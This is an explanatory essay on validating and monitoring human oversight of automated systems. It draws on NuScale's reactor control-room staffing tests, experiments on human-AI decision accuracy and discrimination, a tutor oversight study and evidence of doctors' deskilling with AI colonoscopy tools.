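NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. The usual rules would have required up to 12 licensed operators at the controls, but the company first proposed a crew of six. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews tested that plan in August 2016, each completing three demanding scenarios. NuScale then proposed a crew of three, without the separate engineering adviser that the NRC had introduced after Three Mile Island.

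The NRC's evaluation of the second plan, published by NuScale (2021), describes three new scenarios. One included damage to a reactor core, another combined a severe event in one reactor with trouble in a second, and the third affected every reactor at once. The crews completed every task except an administrative job with no deadline, which they set aside for a more urgent problem. Operators reported high workload at some points, but NuScale judged the overall level acceptable. The NRC approved the plan in May 2021.

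The approval applies only if the safety analysis doesn't rely on operators to deal with any of the accidents that the plant is designed to withstand. There can also be only a few important human actions, such as the two in the tested design, and one operator must be able to recognise the need for them easily and perform them from the control room. Three people could look after the 12 reactors in the test because operators have so little to do in an emergency with this design, so the test isn't evidence that three people can look after 12 reactors of any design.

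The test also had weaknesses. NRC guidance advises against using people who took part in earlier evaluations, yet all the participants had taken part in a previous validation. The NRC accepted them because they had not seen the scenarios, and only 3 of the 20 events had appeared in their training. All three operators also began each scenario in the control room, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC reasoned that the other two could manage until the third returned.

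A more general problem is the small number of crews. NuScale's 2024 plan calls for at least two crews per scenario. If only two take part and both succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With so few crews, completion times are more informative than passes. If 30 minutes are available, two crews that need 6 and 8 minutes are much more reassuring than two that need 27 and 29.

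A test this late in the design may also change very little. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation of the original NuScale design, records that the full validation led to no change in the division of work between people and machines. NuScale improved displays and procedures afterwards. It took the results as confirming its original division of work, which may be right, but by then the procedures, training and staffing all depended on that division, and changing it would have been expensive. Idaho National Laboratory recommends applying these checks throughout the design, so that problems can be found while they are cheaper to fix.

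### Does the person improve the result?

A successful validation shows that people can do the job, but not that an automated system makes fewer mistakes with a person than without one.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to fall short on decision tasks and did better on creative ones. They also tended to outperform both people and AI alone where people were better than the AI, and to fall short where the AI was better.

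Some arithmetic shows why a good system is hard to improve on:

change in accuracy = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of these that the person corrects) − (share that are right × share of these that the person spoils).

Suppose benefits software is right about 90% of claims. An official who reviews its answers corrects half of the mistakes, which adds 5 percentage points to accuracy, but also overturns 8% of the correct answers, which subtracts 7.2. Accuracy falls to 87.8%. If the software improves to 98% and the official behaves the same way, the corrections add only 1 point and the mistaken overrides subtract 7.8. For the review to raise accuracy, the official would now have to overturn less than about 1% of the correct answers.

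The meta-analysis covered experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, so its average describes people working with much weaker AI than today's. As AI improves, more decisions should fall into the group where combinations lost, unless people also learn when not to intervene. The 0.23 figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system today, though the method of comparison is less dated.

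A combination of person and system that is less accurate overall may still be worth having. A wrongful refusal may do more harm than a wrongful payment, so an official who prevents many wrongful refusals but allows a few more wrongful payments could be doing what the agency needs. The test should therefore count the two kinds of error separately. Some safeguards don't have to achieve synergy, the most demanding of Gaube and colleagues' three aims.

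### Overseers and discrimination

Measuring accuracy also reveals little about who the errors affect. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether professionals would prevent an AI system from discriminating in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

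The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they could repay as much or as little of a loan as they liked. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" kind ignored both.

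Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic kind that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

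The warning didn't make participants more sceptical, as they followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Neither AI influenced them much. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. But this influence was enough to change the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender preference but didn't reduce the nationality bias. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

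Participants' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the overseers added their own bias to whatever the AI contributed. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this mainly as distrust of algorithms rather than automation bias, though the generic AI clearly pulled decisions in its direction.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. These participants generally put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness. An override button doesn't help much with that, or with their other two complaints, which were that they needed more guidance on when to overrule the AI and never learned whether their decisions had been right.

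The experiment had a large sample of professionals, but its realism was limited. Hiring someone to add up numbers isn't much like hiring a colleague, and participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice. They also didn't have to face an applicant or worry about a discrimination claim. The experiment is still good evidence that professional status, a warning and freedom to disagree aren't enough by themselves. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer rules for overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

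### Monitoring in service

The discrimination experiment also shows how little an inspector can learn from an override rate alone. People rejected the fair AI's advice about as often as the generic AI's.

The same problem can arise with ordinary errors. Suppose two benefits offices each make 1,000 decisions and override the software 50 times.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
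| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 45 | 15 |
| Overrides that spoiled a correct answer | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 10 | 120 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but Office B makes twelve times as many wrong decisions. To see the difference, someone has to recheck a random sample of decisions, both accepted and overridden, preferably without seeing the software's recommendation. Among 100 accepted recommendations, the reviewer would typically find about nine mistakes at Office B and none or one at Office A. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, because something must have changed in the software, the cases or the officials.

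Planted test cases, like the deliberate mistakes in AESIA's guide, measure the officials more directly. The test needs enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose officials caught 80% of planted errors before the system went into use, and a year later they catch 35 out of 50, or 70%. They may have become less careful, but a result that low would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if nothing had changed. If they catch 140 out of 200, also 70%, a result that low would be very unlikely without a real change. A small office could combine results from several months to get enough cases. The planted errors also have to change over time, since officials may learn to spot the familiar ones. Even then, the test can't cover kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

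Incident reports can reveal unexpected errors. They are less useful for counting errors, because people can't report mistakes they never noticed, and a rise in reports may only mean that staff have become more willing to make them. For nuclear plants, the NRC wants the cause of each significant failure identified, along with any other tasks that cause could affect. Likewise, if one official misses a false income figure, the agency should check whether the screen hides that figure from everyone.

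The NRC asks plants to track how people perform over time, watch the most important actions most closely, and catch any decline before it affects safety, but it doesn't expect them to repeat the full validation. Crews already train regularly in the simulator, so the plant can time actions they may never have to take in a real emergency. It can then compare the results with the times assumed in its safety analysis.

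Other organisations could compare their assumptions with their records in the same way. If the benefits agency finds that reviews are on average much shorter than it assumed, it has a reason to repeat the test with planted errors before any claimant complains.

### Three months of oversight work

Monitoring can show that overseers are getting worse at their work without showing why. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Besides their usual teaching and marking, each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and commented on how it should have behaved.

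This was action research, in which researchers study a real problem, try to improve it and observe what happens. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors had plenty of freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their comments made any difference.

In week 9 the researchers made six changes:

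- A filter let tutors choose conversations by features such as length.
- A shared page let them discuss interesting cases with other tutors.
- An inbox gave them feedback on their comments.
- A "save for later" button let them put a conversation aside.
- A messaging tool let them write to the student concerned.
- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier comments.

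Tutors liked the filter and the shared page best. They also valued the feedback and the change in the assistant, but wanted both more often. They had less to say about the other two features. One tutor used the messaging tool to correct the AI, apparently because it felt more direct than the official method.

The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, with good reason, since their comments changed the assistant only once. A better screen couldn't fix that or settle what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and then the opposite problem in another, and several asked for a common standard. Before anyone could tell which of two conflicting comments was wrong, the teaching team had to decide, for example, how much of a hint was too much.

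The study is useful for finding out what wears overseers down, but it didn't measure whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. It also included only eight tutors, who had the new features for about three weeks. The popular filter might make oversight worse if tutors use it to avoid dull conversations that contain serious errors. A university that adopts it should also assign tutors some conversations at random.

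### Loss of skill

Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because people who learn their subject from a system may become less able to judge it independently. Experienced professionals may instead lose an ability they already had.

Some of the most direct evidence of this comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers studied how doctors who had grown used to such a tool performed without it.

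Researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors at four Polish centres, some from before the AI tool arrived and some from after it became routine. According to The Decoder, the share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. If patients were similar in both periods, doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100 in the later period. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline appeared in several centres and in most of the doctors.

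The study was observational, so other changes, such as in the patients or the workload, could explain part of the drop. It also involved only one AI system. The examinations took place between September 2021 and March 2022, according to ICT&health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*. Six months seems a short time for a very experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the computer pointing things out. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspected overreliance was partly to blame. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but this study can't distinguish between them.

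One study of 19 doctors needs replication before anyone treats a decline of 6 percentage points as the normal effect of using AI. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to start using the tool at different times and test them all on the same recorded examinations.

Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI, along with training and performance monitoring. This is sensible, but there is little evidence on how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures fell anyway. Occasional unaided work may therefore not be enough, although the decline might have been worse without it.

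Practising without AI on real patients could also mean that doctors miss some adenomas, because AI tends to increase the number they find. Two ways to avoid this need testing. A hospital could have doctors search recorded examinations with known answers, which would also give them feedback they don't get in a normal working day. Or a doctor could examine the bowel first and then switch on the AI for a second look, although this would make the procedure longer.

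Rotating people away from a monitoring screen every half hour is meant to protect their attention, and earlier research on vigilance gives some reason to expect it to help. Rotating them between overseeing the work and doing it themselves is meant to protect their skill, but this kind of rotation has been tested much less. An employer that tries it should measure how well people do the work unaided, before the rotation starts and every few months afterwards, to find out whether it is worth paying for.

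### Laboratory results and professional practice

Jamieson and Skraaning's objection also applies to many experiments on oversight. These use students or members of the public, so they may understate what professionals can do. The NuScale crews, for instance, handled several simultaneous emergencies that would have overwhelmed a group of students.

The usual reply is that real workplaces add time pressure, fatigue and interruptions, which make people perform worse than in a quiet laboratory. People also try harder when researchers are watching. The NRC warns of this even in tests with professional crews, and notes that a simulator may leave out the conflict between safety and productivity. Shutting down a real reactor could cost the company a great deal of money, a pressure that operators in a simulator don't face.

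Both points are right, but there's no reason to assume they cancel out. Expertise seems to help most when people are tested on the task they trained for. The hiring and banking professionals in the discrimination experiment had relevant experience but an unfamiliar task, and they didn't prevent discrimination. The Polish doctors were doing their own jobs on real patients, and many still found fewer adenomas than before. More exposure to a bad system may not be enough either. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

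An organisation that expects its staff to do better than the people in such experiments should have to show that they do. For the benefits agency, that means testing its own officials with their normal caseload, with some of the test files given in the last hour of the day.

### When the tests fail

Suppose the agency's software recommends 10,000 refusals a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. The agency assumed its officials would catch 80% of the errors, leaving 200 wrongful refusals. In the test they catch only 40%, which would leave 600. A regulator then has three main options.

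It can require a **redesign**, which makes sense if the test shows what the officials lack. If they missed errors because the income record was on another screen, the agency can put it beside the recommendation. The agency then has to repeat the test, since a plausible remedy may not work. The NRC generally wants companies to check a correction with the same method that found the problem, and to make sure the correction hasn't caused a new one. It also asks them to consider small problems together, because several minor flaws in one task can be as dangerous as one serious flaw.

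The regulator can **restrict the use** of the system. The agency might keep the software for simple claims, where it is rarely wrong, and have officials decide the complicated ones without a recommendation. It could also limit how many files each official reviews in a day. NuScale's approval is similarly limited, since it covers a crew of three operators only while their workload is low. The restriction has to be easy to check, and the agency still needs to measure how well officials decide the complicated claims alone.

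Finally, the regulator can **stop counting the person as a safeguard**. It would assess the system as if the officials caught nothing and all 1,000 wrongful refusals reached claimants. If that is unacceptable, the agency needs another protection, such as continuing payments until an appeal is over, or it can't use the software. This is the right choice where no support could make the job possible, as with a driver who gets one second's warning. It may also be right after several redesigns have failed. The officials could still explain decisions and listen to claimants.

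During any of this, the agency shouldn't keep using the system as though it had passed. The regulator should also ask for every test result, including failures. If a poor design has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests it five times with new participants has a 41% chance of at least one pass.

The EU's data protection supervisor says that adding a person to a system shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). Once a test has shown that officials miss 60% of the wrongful refusals, the agency can't fairly discipline an individual official for missing one.
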